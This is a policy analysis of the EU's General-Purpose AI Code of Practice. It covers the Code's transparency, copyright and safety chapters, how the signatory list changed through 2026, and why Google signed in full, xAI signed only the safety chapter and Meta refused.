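# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI: who signed, who signed in part and who refused

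## The Code's three chapters and the list of signatories

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the Code on 10 July 2025. Thirteen independent experts wrote it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The stakeholders included developers, academics, rightsholders and civil society groups.

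The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts duties on every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The Act states each duty in only a few lines, and the Code spells out what a provider can do to fulfil it. A provider that follows the Code can point to it when the regulator, the Commission's AI Office, asks for evidence. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office gained the power to enforce them only a year later, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

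### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 covers all providers. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 53* page has four duties, lettered (a) to (d):

- (a) Keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request.
- (b) Give companies that build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
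- (c) Put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law. EU law lets rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining, and the policy must include a way to find and respect those reservations.
- (d) Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office.

Providers are exempt from duties (a) and (b) for models they release under a free and open-source licence, if they make the weights, the architecture and the usage information public. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

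Article 3(65) of the Act defines "systemic risk", roughly, as a risk that comes from the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models, has a significant effect on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The effect may come from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. In practice, it is simpler to start from training compute, because the Act presumes that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, whose *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists this step first among the additional duties.

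Most of those additional duties, which apply on top of Article 53, are in Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model, including by having testers deliberately try to make it fail or misbehave (adversarial testing). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and secure both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces the wording of these duties.

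Under both articles, a provider "may rely" on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. A harmonised standard is a technical norm that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. It would carry more legal weight than the Code because complying with it gives a provider a presumption of conformity under Article 53(4), while complying with a code does not. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard has to demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance, which the Commission assesses. The duties are the same whether or not a provider signs the Code.

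### What is in each chapter

| Chapter | Article it serves | Commitments | Whom it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Article 53(1)(a) and (b) | 1 | All providers, except for open-source models without systemic risk |
| Copyright | Article 53(1)(c) | 1 | All providers |
| Safety and Security | Article 55 | 10 | Providers of models with systemic risk |

The first two chapters contain only one commitment each, but each commitment includes several measures. Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory documents each model, for which the Code supplies a Model Documentation Form, and passes the relevant parts to the AI Office and to companies building on the model. The signatory must also check the documentation's quality and integrity, keep it as evidence of compliance and protect it from unintended changes, according to Covington's *AI Office publishes final version of the Code of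 Practice* (2025).

The Copyright chapter has five measures. A signatory adopts a copyright policy. When crawling the web, it collects only content it can lawfully access and respects machine-readable reservations of rights. It also takes steps to keep its models from producing infringing output and names a contact point for rightsholders' complaints. An earlier draft would also have required signatories to obtain adequate information about training content they had not gathered directly, but the drafters dropped this. Covington notes that following the chapter does not guarantee compliance with EU copyright law. The chapter helps providers meet the AI Act's duty to have a copyright policy, but a court hearing an infringement claim would still apply copyright law.

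Duty (d), the public summary of training content, sits outside the Code altogether. Signatories and non-signatories alike use the AI Office's template for it.

Safety and Security is by far the longest chapter. Its first commitment is to write a framework for how the company manages systemic risk. Under the next commitments, the signatory identifies the risks a model might pose, analyses them, and decides whether they are acceptable before going ahead. The commitments after those cover safety mitigations, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, and security mitigations against theft of the model. The signatory reports all this to the AI Office in a document for each model. The remaining commitments cover serious incidents, record-keeping, publication, and who inside the company is responsible for systemic risk.

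### How a provider signs

A provider signs the Code by filling in a form and emailing it to the AI Office. The signature must come from someone with authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive, according to the European Commission's *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission explains in its questions and answers on signing that potential future providers can also sign, so a company can join before it has a model on the market.

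The Code has no signing deadline, and the Commission says providers may sign at any time. It asked existing providers to sign before 1 August 2025 because it wanted to know who intended to follow the Code before the duties took effect on 2 August. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) described this as something that providers with a model already on the market needed to do, but the Commission only requested it.

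MLex's *AI model providers told they can opt out* reported that the Commission confirmed in July 2025 that providers could adhere to only parts of the Code. A company that opts out of a chapter can't use the Code to help prove that it complies with the duties that chapter covers.

Under Article 56(7) of the Act, a provider whose models pose no systemic risk may limit its adherence to the duties in Article 53, unless it explicitly declares an interest in joining the full code. It can still sign the Safety and Security chapter, in which case the European Commission expects it to specify which of its models will follow the chapter's measures.

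A signatory may withdraw at any time. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years and will invite signatories to sign the new version if the text changes.

Signing is a statement of intent, and the AI Office does not expect a company to have implemented every commitment when it signs. The Office gives the example of cybersecurity, where new protections take time to build. A signatory with commitments still to implement has not automatically broken the Code, and the Office has said it will treat such a company as acting in good faith and work with it.

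### The list from August 2025 to September 2026

The Commission published the names of the first signatories on 1 August 2025, the day it confirmed the Code as an official compliance tool. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*.

That first list had 26 names and survives in a PDF generated on 4 August 2025 from the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It included most of the best-known Western developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was not among the 26. The page stated separately, under the list, that xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and every later copy has kept that arrangement.

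The copy of the European Commission's page stored on 17 April 2026 lists 28 names. The Commission had added Black Forest Labs, a German developer of image models, and LINAGORA, a French software company. It had also changed the entry "Re-AuditIA" to "re-inventa" without explanation. This may be the same organisation under a new name.

Then the list shrank. The copy that the European Commission page left on 1 August 2026 has 21 names. Eight small entities had gone:

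- Accexible
- AI Alignment Solutions
- Cyber Institute
- Euc Inovação Portugal
- Humane Technology
- Lawise
- re-inventa
- Virtuo Turing

One name was new, AI Studio Delta.

The removals are hard to date precisely. A newsletter of 3 February 2026, *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026), counted 29 signatories, which fits 28 names plus xAI. The April copy also lists the 28, but the archive may have stored an outdated version. The copy lacks a passage about the signatory taskforce that the AI Office had set up at the start of February, while a European Commission page captured only two days later includes it. The eight names probably disappeared between early February and 1 August 2026, the day before the AI Office's enforcement powers began.

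The Commission does not explain the removals on its page. Under the signing rules, a signatory can withdraw. A company could also remain a signatory but leave the public list, because the Commission lists only signatories that agree to be listed. The Commission may also have reviewed the list before enforcement started and removed organisations that did not provide a general-purpose model. That would fit the timing and the size of the entities, but it is a guess.

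The most recent dated copy of the European Commission page, from 9 September 2026, has the same 21 names as the August one:

- **North American companies:** Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI, ServiceNow and WRITER.
- **European companies:** Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Mistral AI and Pleias.
- **Others:** AI Studio Delta, Bria AI and Open Hippo.

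The number of signatories had fallen by a quarter since the spring, but no major developer had left. The total is therefore a poor guide to the Code's reach. A one-person consultancy counts as much as OpenAI, while the Safety and Security chapter matters only for the few companies training the most advanced models.

### What the list leaves open

Except for xAI, the list does not show which chapters each company signed. It does not show, for example, whether Fastweb, an Italian telecoms company, signed two chapters or all three. A provider without a systemic-risk model may leave the Safety and Security chapter unsigned, so being listed does not prove that a company accepted the whole Code.

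The doubt is smaller for the largest developers. If Google or OpenAI had not signed the Safety and Security chapter, the Commission would probably have said so, as it did when xAI signed only that chapter. But this is an inference from one case, and the Commission has not promised to flag every partial signature.

The taskforce, where members discuss with the AI Office how to apply the Code in practice, has a separate membership list. Most signatories have joined, as Werner (2026) reported in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*. Joining is optional, so a company missing from the taskforce list may still have signed the Code.

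Meta, Apple, Nvidia and the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek are all absent from the Commission's list. Meta has publicly refused to sign, but absence alone does not show that a company has refused. It may still be deciding, since there is no deadline, or may have chosen to prove compliance another way without announcing it. It may believe that it does not place a general-purpose model on the EU market and so has no need to sign. It may even have signed and chosen not to be listed, although a large developer would have little reason to hide a signature that is meant to earn trust.

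The code for general-purpose AI is likely to be confused with a separate EU code on marking and labelling AI-generated content, which the Commission opened for signature in 2026 and which covers different duties under the AI Act. The Commission lists Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the companies that have committed to the labelling code, but Meta is still not on the list of signatories to the general-purpose code. A headline reporting that Meta has signed "the EU's AI code" may well be accurate about the labelling code.

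## Google and xAI: the same complaint about copyright, two different decisions

Google and xAI announced their decisions on the Code a day apart, at the end of July 2025, and both objected to its approach to copyright. Google signed all three chapters anyway. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties on documentation and copyright.

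### The two statements

Kent Walker, president of global affairs at Google's parent company Alphabet, announced in a blog post on 30 July that Google would sign the Code, as Kroet reported in *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns*. Google had at first opposed the Code as too harsh, according to Whitwam (2025) in *Google confirms it will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*.

In the post, Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Walker wrote that the final version came closer to supporting Europe's economic goals than the Code had when drafting began. But Walker was still concerned that the Act and the Code would slow down the development and use of AI in Europe, and gave three examples:

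- departures from EU copyright law
- steps that slow approvals
- requirements that expose trade secrets

Walker did not say which measures these were. Google promised to work with the AI Office to keep the Code "proportionate", and it signed in full, as MLex's *Google signs EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) reported.

xAI published its statement the next day on X, Elon Musk's social network. It wrote that it supports AI safety and would sign the chapter on safety and security, according to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*. It called other requirements in the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and the copyright provisions an overreach. Like Google, it named no particular measure. xAI did not answer when Reuters asked whether it would also sign the other two chapters, but the Commission's first list of signatories soon showed that it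 had not.

### The Transparency chapter and trade secrets

Under the Transparency chapter, a signatory must have a file on each model ready when the model goes on the EU market. The signatory can fill in the Model Documentation Form or record the same information in its own format. The form covers the model's architecture, design, training methods, data sources and energy consumption, according to the AI news site The Decoder. The signatory must update the file when the model changes and keep old versions for ten years after the model's release.

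The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* marks each item with who should receive it. The terms differ a lot between recipients:

- The AI Office and national authorities receive information only when the AI Office requests it. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and may cover only the items strictly necessary for the task at hand.
- Companies that build on the model receive the items marked for them without having to ask. They can request more if they need it to understand the model or to comply with the Act, and the signatory must normally answer within 14 days.
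- The public has no right to any of it. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing some of the information.

The chapter's introductory note, which the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter* reproduces, also cites Article 78 of the Act. Article 78 requires everyone who receives information from the form to keep it confidential, including trade secrets, and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. When a company building on the model requests extra information, the signatory can consider the need to protect its own trade secrets.

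Google's third worry is therefore weak if it is about publication, but stronger if it is about trusting others with sensitive information. A confidentiality rule does not prevent a hack or a leak, and a company building on a Google model may also compete with Google.

Still, signing adds little to this risk, and the complaint about trade secrets is mostly about the Act, because Article 53 would oblige Google to share such information even if it had refused to sign.

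### The five copyright measures

The Copyright chapter builds on the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which lets rightsholders opt out of text and data mining. Unless they do, anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it to train AI. Much therefore depends on how rightsholders opt out and whether AI developers notice. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, hosts the full text of the chapter.

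Under Measure 1.1, a signatory describes its copyright policy in a single document covering all the general-purpose models it places on the EU market, and makes specific people responsible for carrying it out. The Code encourages signatories to publish a summary of the policy but does not oblige them to.

Measure 1.2 bars a signatory's web crawlers, the programs that collect pages automatically, from getting around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as "persistently and repeatedly" infringing copyright on a commercial scale.

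Measure 1.3, the most detailed, covers opt-outs. A signatory's crawlers must follow robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner states which crawlers may visit which pages. The signatory must also respect other machine-readable opt-outs, such as image metadata, if a European or international standards body has adopted the method. Methods that no such body has adopted also count if they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed on in discussions that the EU facilitates.

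Signatories also have to publish information about their crawlers and how those crawlers handle opt-outs, and offer rightsholders automatic notice of changes. The Code encourages companies that run a search engine, such as Google and Microsoft, to make sure that a website doesn't suffer in search results because it has opted out of AI training.

Measure 1.4 covers what the model produces. The signatory must put in place proportionate technical safeguards that stop the model from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way, and must forbid infringing uses in its terms of service. The measure applies to the signatory's own products and to models it supplies to other companies.

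Under Measure 1.5, the signatory names a contact point and sets up a way for rightsholders to complain if the signatory breaks these commitments. It must deal with complaints within a reasonable time, but may disregard those that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat an earlier one from the same rightsholder.

### How far the text supports Google's other two worries

The chapter leaves EU copyright law unchanged, so a use of a book or photograph that was lawful before Google signed is still lawful now. It is therefore not obvious how the chapter could depart from that law.

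The chapter does, however, include promises that Article 53 of the Act doesn't mention, such as a complaints procedure and safeguards on a model's output. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, objected to some of these when the final text came out. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that the association's policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said the provisions on complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

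The companies' best argument concerns the second half of Measure 1.3, which commits signatories to respecting opt-out methods that others may agree on later, before they know what these will be or how much they will cost. The issue was still open in September 2026, when Wham (2026) argued in *Copyright & AI* that the Commission should support international standards and avoid mandating opt-out methods that don't work well.

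Kroet reported that rightsholders had criticised the drafting process because they feared that the Code would violate copyright rules. Companies and rightsholders therefore both complained that the Code departs from copyright law, the companies because they feared new burdens and the rightsholders because they feared weaker protection.

Walker's worry about "steps that slow approvals" fits neither of the chapters xAI turned down. A signatory must have its documentation ready when it releases a model, which takes work, but nobody outside the company has to approve the release. Walker may have been thinking of the Safety and Security chapter, which requires a company to judge a model's systemic risks acceptable before going ahead. If so, xAI accepted the chapter most likely to delay a release.

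Google's reservations seem to have no legal effect. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing describes how a company can opt out of a chapter or withdraw its signature, but does not mention signing with reservations. The Commission lists Google as a signatory without qualification. It intends to monitor whether signatories adhere to the Code, so it can hold Google to the measures that Walker criticised.

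### Which duties xAI has to prove on its own

The European Commission states below its list of signatories that xAI will have to show that it complies with the obligations on transparency and copyright through "alternative adequate means". The table compares the two companies' routes to compliance.

| Duty under the AI Act | Google's route | xAI's route |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, Article 53(1)(a) | Transparency chapter | Alternative adequate means |
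| Information for companies building on the model, Article 53(1)(b) | Transparency chapter | Alternative adequate means |
| Copyright policy, Article 53(1)(c) | Copyright chapter | Alternative adequate means |
| Public summary of training content, Article 53(1)(d) | Commission template | Commission template |
| Systemic-risk duties, Article 55 | Safety and Security chapter | Safety and Security chapter |

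xAI can choose the format of its technical documentation, but it has to persuade the AI Office that the contents satisfy the Act. It could even fill in the Model Documentation Form, which anyone can download, without signing the chapter. Outsiders cannot check whether it has done so, because this documentation goes only to the authorities.

Companies that build products on Grok are in a slightly weaker position than those that build on Google's Gemini models. They have the same rights under the Act, but xAI, unlike Google, has not promised to answer their requests within 14 days.

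xAI's decision not to sign the whole code makes the most difference to its copyright policy. It has not committed to a complaints procedure, to safeguards on its models' output or to opt-out methods that others have yet to agree on. But it has avoided fewer obligations than its complaints of overreach suggest. The core of Measure 1.3 is already in Article 53, which requires a policy to identify and respect copyright holders' opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies", so xAI must still respect opt-outs even though it can choose how to detect them.

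The AI Office seems to use the Code as its reference point for all providers. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, concludes from the Office's first formal requests that the Office expects providers either to have signed the Code or to comply with its three chapters in another way.

### What xAI has published on safety

xAI's published safety framework has moved closer to the chapter that it signed. In a version from December 2025, xAI (2025) declared that the framework complied with California's law on frontier AI and discussed two major categories of risk. In the version that took effect on 30 June 2026, about a month before the AI Office could start enforcing the Act, xAI (2026) cites the Code's Safety and Security chapter and adopts its four main risks:

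- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive cyber operations
- loss of human control over a model
- harmful manipulation

xAI commits in it to a full assessment of these risks at least once a year, and to releasing a model only if it finds the risks acceptable. The framework is vague about what "acceptable" means. xAI writes that it uses "a set of benchmarks" for most of the risks without naming any, and it mentions risk tiers without defining them. A reader can't tell which test result would stop a release. The AI Office may know more, because signatories also have to report to it on each model.

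### The public summary of training content

Google and xAI have the same duty to publish a summary of their training content, because that duty falls outside the Code. The European Commission released the template for the summary on 24 July 2025, and its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summary should help rightsholders and others exercise their rights.

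xAI published its first summary, for Grok 4.5, in July 2026. According to xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), the training data included more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text and more than a billion images. It also included over a million hours each of audio and video. xAI answered "Yes" to all six questions about types of source, which range from licensed works and crawled websites to users' conversations with Grok.

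These figures are less informative than they seem, because the template has only three size bands and the top one has no upper limit. Maynard points out in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* that a small open model with three billion parameters falls into the same text band as Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

Signing the Code does not guarantee a fuller summary. Maynard found that Google had answered only three of the six questions about sources in its summary for Gemini 3 Pro. Before xAI published its first summary, Maynard had noted that xAI, Anthropic and Mistral had not yet used the template, although Anthropic and Mistral are on the Commission's list of signatories. This was not necessarily a breach, because providers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025. Newer models need one straight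 away.

xAI's summary has a clear gap of its own. Developers that collect data online must publish a list of the websites that supplied the most data, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. In July, xAI named only types of website, such as research repositories, patent databases and community sites. A rightsholder can't tell from this whether xAI used a particular site.

### The August update and the merger with SpaceX

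The company published a second version on 12 August 2026, when it released Grok 4.6, an update of Grok 4.5. By then xAI had merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names the provider as "SpacexAI LLC", formerly xAI LLC.

The merger has not changed the company's position on the Code. On the template, providers state whether they have signed a code with commitments to respect copyright opt-outs, and the company ticked "No" both before and after the change of name. Those commitments are in the Copyright chapter, so a company that signed only the Safety and Security chapter would correctly tick "No". Maynard takes the July answer to mean that xAI did not sign the Code at all, but the Commission's list from September 2026 still shows xAI, under its old name, as having signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

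The August version is more informative than the July one and is the best public account of what the company does in place of the Copyright chapter. In July, the only opt-out xAI described was for X users who don't want it to train on their posts. In August, SpacexAI added that it respects instructions not to use crawled web content for training. It does not specify which instructions it follows, such as robots.txt or metadata, although the template requires providers to describe the opt-out protocols they honour.

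SpacexAI also disclosed that it uses a US government list of "notorious markets" as "a signal" when it decides which pirate websites to exclude. Its description of these sites as "persistently and repeatedly infringing copyright" closely follows the wording of Measure 1.2. Its commitment is weaker, however, because signatories have to exclude every site that European courts or authorities have recognised as a serious infringer, while SpacexAI only takes the US list into account.

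The list of websites is still missing, and the only site SpacexAI names is X, its own platform. The summary has no field for output safeguards or a complaints procedure, so it does not show whether the company has an equivalent of Measures 1.4 and 1.5. The company does not appear to have published a separate copyright policy either. It may have an unpublished one, since neither the Act nor the Code requires a provider to publish its policy.

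The Commission has not said whether it considers these measures adequate. In late August 2026 it asked more than 30 AI companies how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, but it did not say whether SpacexAI was one of them.

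## Meta's refusal to sign

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, twelve days before Google announced that it would. It turned down all three chapters, including the Safety and Security chapter that xAI accepted, so it can't use any part of the Code to show that it complies with the AI Act.

### Kaplan's statement

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, explained the decision in a LinkedIn post eight days after the Commission published the Code. Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025) quotes his two legal objections, that the Code "introduces a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and that it contains "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

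Kaplan's third objection was that this overreach would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe" and stunt European companies that want to build on those models, according to the post as quoted by Kroet in *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*.

Kaplan cited in support a letter from 44 large European businesses, including Airbus, Bosch, Siemens and SAP, that asked the Commission to "Stop the Clock", as TipRanks reported. The letter's signatories wanted a two-year pause, according to Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025). The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that the French AI developer Mistral was among the European companies that asked for a two-year delay to the Act, and that the Commission declined. Mistral later signed the Code despite having wanted the delay.

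In the passages these outlets quote, Kaplan does not name any particular measure. He had been only slightly more specific in February 2025, when the Code was still a draft. At a Meta event in Brussels, he called it "unworkable and infeasible" and said it added "unnecessary hurdles for Western open-source AI models", according to Agence Europe. Eight industry groups had complained a month earlier that the draft added requirements outside the scope of the Act, so that objection was at least six months old when Kaplan made it about the final text.

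### Legal uncertainty

Kaplan is right that following the Code does not guarantee compliance with the Act. The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states at the outset that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Partly for this reason, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* concludes that the Code does not provide legal certainty.

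The chapter also relies on terms whose meaning will shift. Signatories must often match the "state of the art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what providers already accept as best practice, so measures that satisfy the Code this year may fall short next year. Signatories also agree to interpret every measure in light of its purpose, so relying on a narrow reading of the words is risky.

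Refusing to sign doesn't make Meta's legal position any more certain. Article 55 has vague terms of its own, such as an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", and a company that doesn't sign the Code has to persuade the European Commission that its own methods are good enough. The Commission claims only that signatories get more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways, which is probably true. The best argument on Meta's side is that signing gives the AI Office a long list of specific promises to check a company against.

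Some of the uncertainty comes from the Act itself. In a statement published with the *Safety & Security Chapter* on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs and vice-chairs who drafted the chapter say they wrote it for about 5 to 15 providers. They warn that hundreds of models may pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 computing operations within a few years, and they ask the Commission to narrow the scope. The broad scope is a problem for smaller developers, but a company like Meta that competes with OpenAI and Google would expect the systemic-risk duties to apply to it even if the Commission narrowed the scope.

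### Does the Code go beyond Article 55?

The scope objection is easier to test, because readers can check the Code against the Act. The table compares four of the chapter's requirements with the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page.

| Subject | Article 55 | Safety and Security chapter | What the Code adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | Report "without undue delay" | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Detail |
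| Testing before release | Evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing | The same, normally with independent external evaluators as well | Arguably a duty |
| Reporting to the AI Office | Serious incidents and corrective measures | A Model Report on every model, by the time of release | Arguably a duty |
| Outside access after release | Not mentioned | Free access for independent evaluators | A duty, unless it counts as part of risk assessment |

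The incident deadlines are plainly within the scope of the Act. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Act requires reporting without "undue delay", and someone has to define that term, even though a company may find two days too short.

External evaluation is a closer call. Article 55 requires providers to test their models but does not specify who should do the testing. Recital 114 of the Act, which the Code cites in its commitment on risk analysis, mentions independent external testing as an option where appropriate, and recitals only explain a law. Under the Code, external testing is the default, with two exceptions:

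- The model is similarly safe or safer than one that has already gone through the process.
- The company has searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to find a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

The Code goes furthest in what it requires after release. A signatory must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to its most capable model, including the model's written reasoning where available. It must also give them access to the version with the fewest safety mitigations. The signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can normally delay publication of their findings by at most 30 business days. Article 55 contains no similar requirements. The drafters could reply that the Article requires providers to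 assess risks from the use of a model, which continues after release, and that outside testers are one way to find those risks. That is a reasonable defence of the measure, but it is hard to argue that the Article requires it.

The Model Report also contains much more than the incident reports in Article 55. In it, the signatory justifies accepting the model's risks and provides all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. The signatory also outlines its plans for developing the model further over the next six months, which a company may well consider some of its most sensitive information. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them, and usually gets an update every six months for the company's most capable models.

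However, the Code bases the Model Report partly on Article 56(5) of the Act, which covers how participants in a code report to the AI Office. Lawmakers therefore expected signatories to report more than Article 55 alone requires.

Kaplan's February complaint about open models also has some basis in the final text. If a signatory finds a model's risks unacceptable, it may have to withdraw or recall the model, but nobody can recall weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) once people have downloaded them. Safety mitigations must also withstand attempts to remove them by further training, which is much harder to ensure when anyone can retrain the model. But the Code makes some allowance for open models, since its requirements for security against theft end once the weights are public.

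So Kaplan could have named a few measures that go beyond the wording of Article 55, but his phrase "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" is still an exaggeration. Each of the measures serves a duty in the Act, and the dispute is over how much a company must do to fulfil it.

### The reply: adequate and optional

On 1 August 2025 the Commission concluded that the Code meets the Act's adequacy requirements and contributes to its proper application, according to Digital Policy Alert. The AI Board, which represents the member states, separately found the Code adequate. The law firm Paul Weiss quotes a description of the Code as guidance that helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

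The finding of adequacy only partly addresses Kaplan's objection. It means that following the Code is enough to demonstrate compliance, but the Code could still go beyond what the law requires. The Commission also had a stake in the outcome because it had organised the drafting.

The stronger reply to Kaplan's objection is that the Code is optional. If external evaluation goes beyond what Article 55 requires, Meta can decline to promise it and comply with the Article in another way. The objection explains why Meta didn't sign, but it doesn't show that the Code imposes anything on companies that don't sign.

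This reply holds if the AI Office accepts a risk assessment from those companies without external evaluators or a Model Report, because the extra demands are then voluntary. If the Office treats the Code as the minimum for everyone, the demands become duties in practice, and Kaplan's objection is stronger.

### The open-source exemption and the Muse models

There is no sign that Meta has changed its position on the Code, and it was still missing from the Commission's list in September 2026. However, changes to its models have made the Act's open-source exemption less useful to it.

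When Kaplan announced the refusal, Meta was best known for Llama, a family of models whose weights anyone could download. But the AI Act's open-source exemption lifts only the two documentation duties in Article 53, and open-source models with systemic risk still face the additional duties, as the European Commission confirms in its FAQ.

In 2026 Meta moved to a new family called Muse, and it has kept its flagship models closed so far:

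- **Muse Spark** came out in April with closed weights.
- **Muse Spark 1.3** followed in September. Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights but still planned to publish those of version 1.2, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.
- **Muse Wonder**, Meta's most capable model at its release in October, also came out without a decision on its weights.

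Meta has published the weights of a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. Constantin (2026) argues in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that the decision on Muse Wonder's weights will determine Meta's obligations under the AI Act. That holds only if Muse Wonder poses no systemic risk as the Act defines it, and Meta's marketing suggests that the model does pose such a risk. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. Meta says that Muse Wonder matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work, but it published no benchmarks with the claim. The Commission does not appear to have announced a classification for any Muse model.

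Meta now offers at least one Muse model in the EU through an agent, also called Muse, that handles tasks such as email and purchases for users. Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) announced the EU launch on 7 December 2026. Adults can use the agent on iOS, Android and the web, according to GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls for access* (2026).

The agent runs on Muse Spark, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026), which does not specify the version. It is less clear whether Europeans can use Muse Wonder. Meta planned to use it for the agent's paid tier, but iTouch.hu reported that Meta had not confirmed subscription prices for the region. Developers can use Muse Wonder through Meta's API, though Constantin does not specify in which countries.

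The launch dates are a weak test of Kaplan's economic claim. Meta launched the agent in the United States on 8 September, in the United Kingdom in November and in the EU in December. European rules may have contributed to the three-month wait in the EU, but the code is an unlikely cause because Meta never signed it. Users in the UK, where the AI Act does not apply, also waited about two months.

### The voluntary commitments that Meta did sign

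Meta has signed the EU's separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission lists Meta under Section 1, for providers of generative AI systems, but not under Section 2, for organisations that use them. By 18 November 2026 the labelling code had 266 signatories, far more than the general-purpose code.

Independent experts drafted both codes, the Commission and the AI Board found both adequate, and companies can use either to demonstrate compliance with duties that apply to them anyway. Meta therefore has no objection in principle to EU codes of practice. The labelling code covers a much narrower subject, which may have made it easier to accept.

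In late September 2026, Meta signed safety commitments at the White House with Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, undergo independent audits, and have an independent board-level committee review progress reports on their internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The White House announced no way to enforce the commitments, and President Trump called them "morally binding".

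*'This is a start'* (Stan, 2026) cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the accord to Trump and then drafted it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House meeting but, unlike Meta, did not sign the accord. Both have signed the EU's general-purpose code, which Meta refused to sign.

Meta signed the White House commitments, so its refusal to sign the EU code is hard to explain as opposition to outside scrutiny as such. Audits of a company's controls differ from outside tests of its models, but both let independent experts examine its safety work. Government involvement may matter more to Meta. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* that, in June 2026, Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to submit its models for federal review. The White House commitments rely on auditors and company boards, whereas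 a signatory to the EU code's Safety and Security chapter must send its Model Reports to a regulator.

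## What follows from not signing

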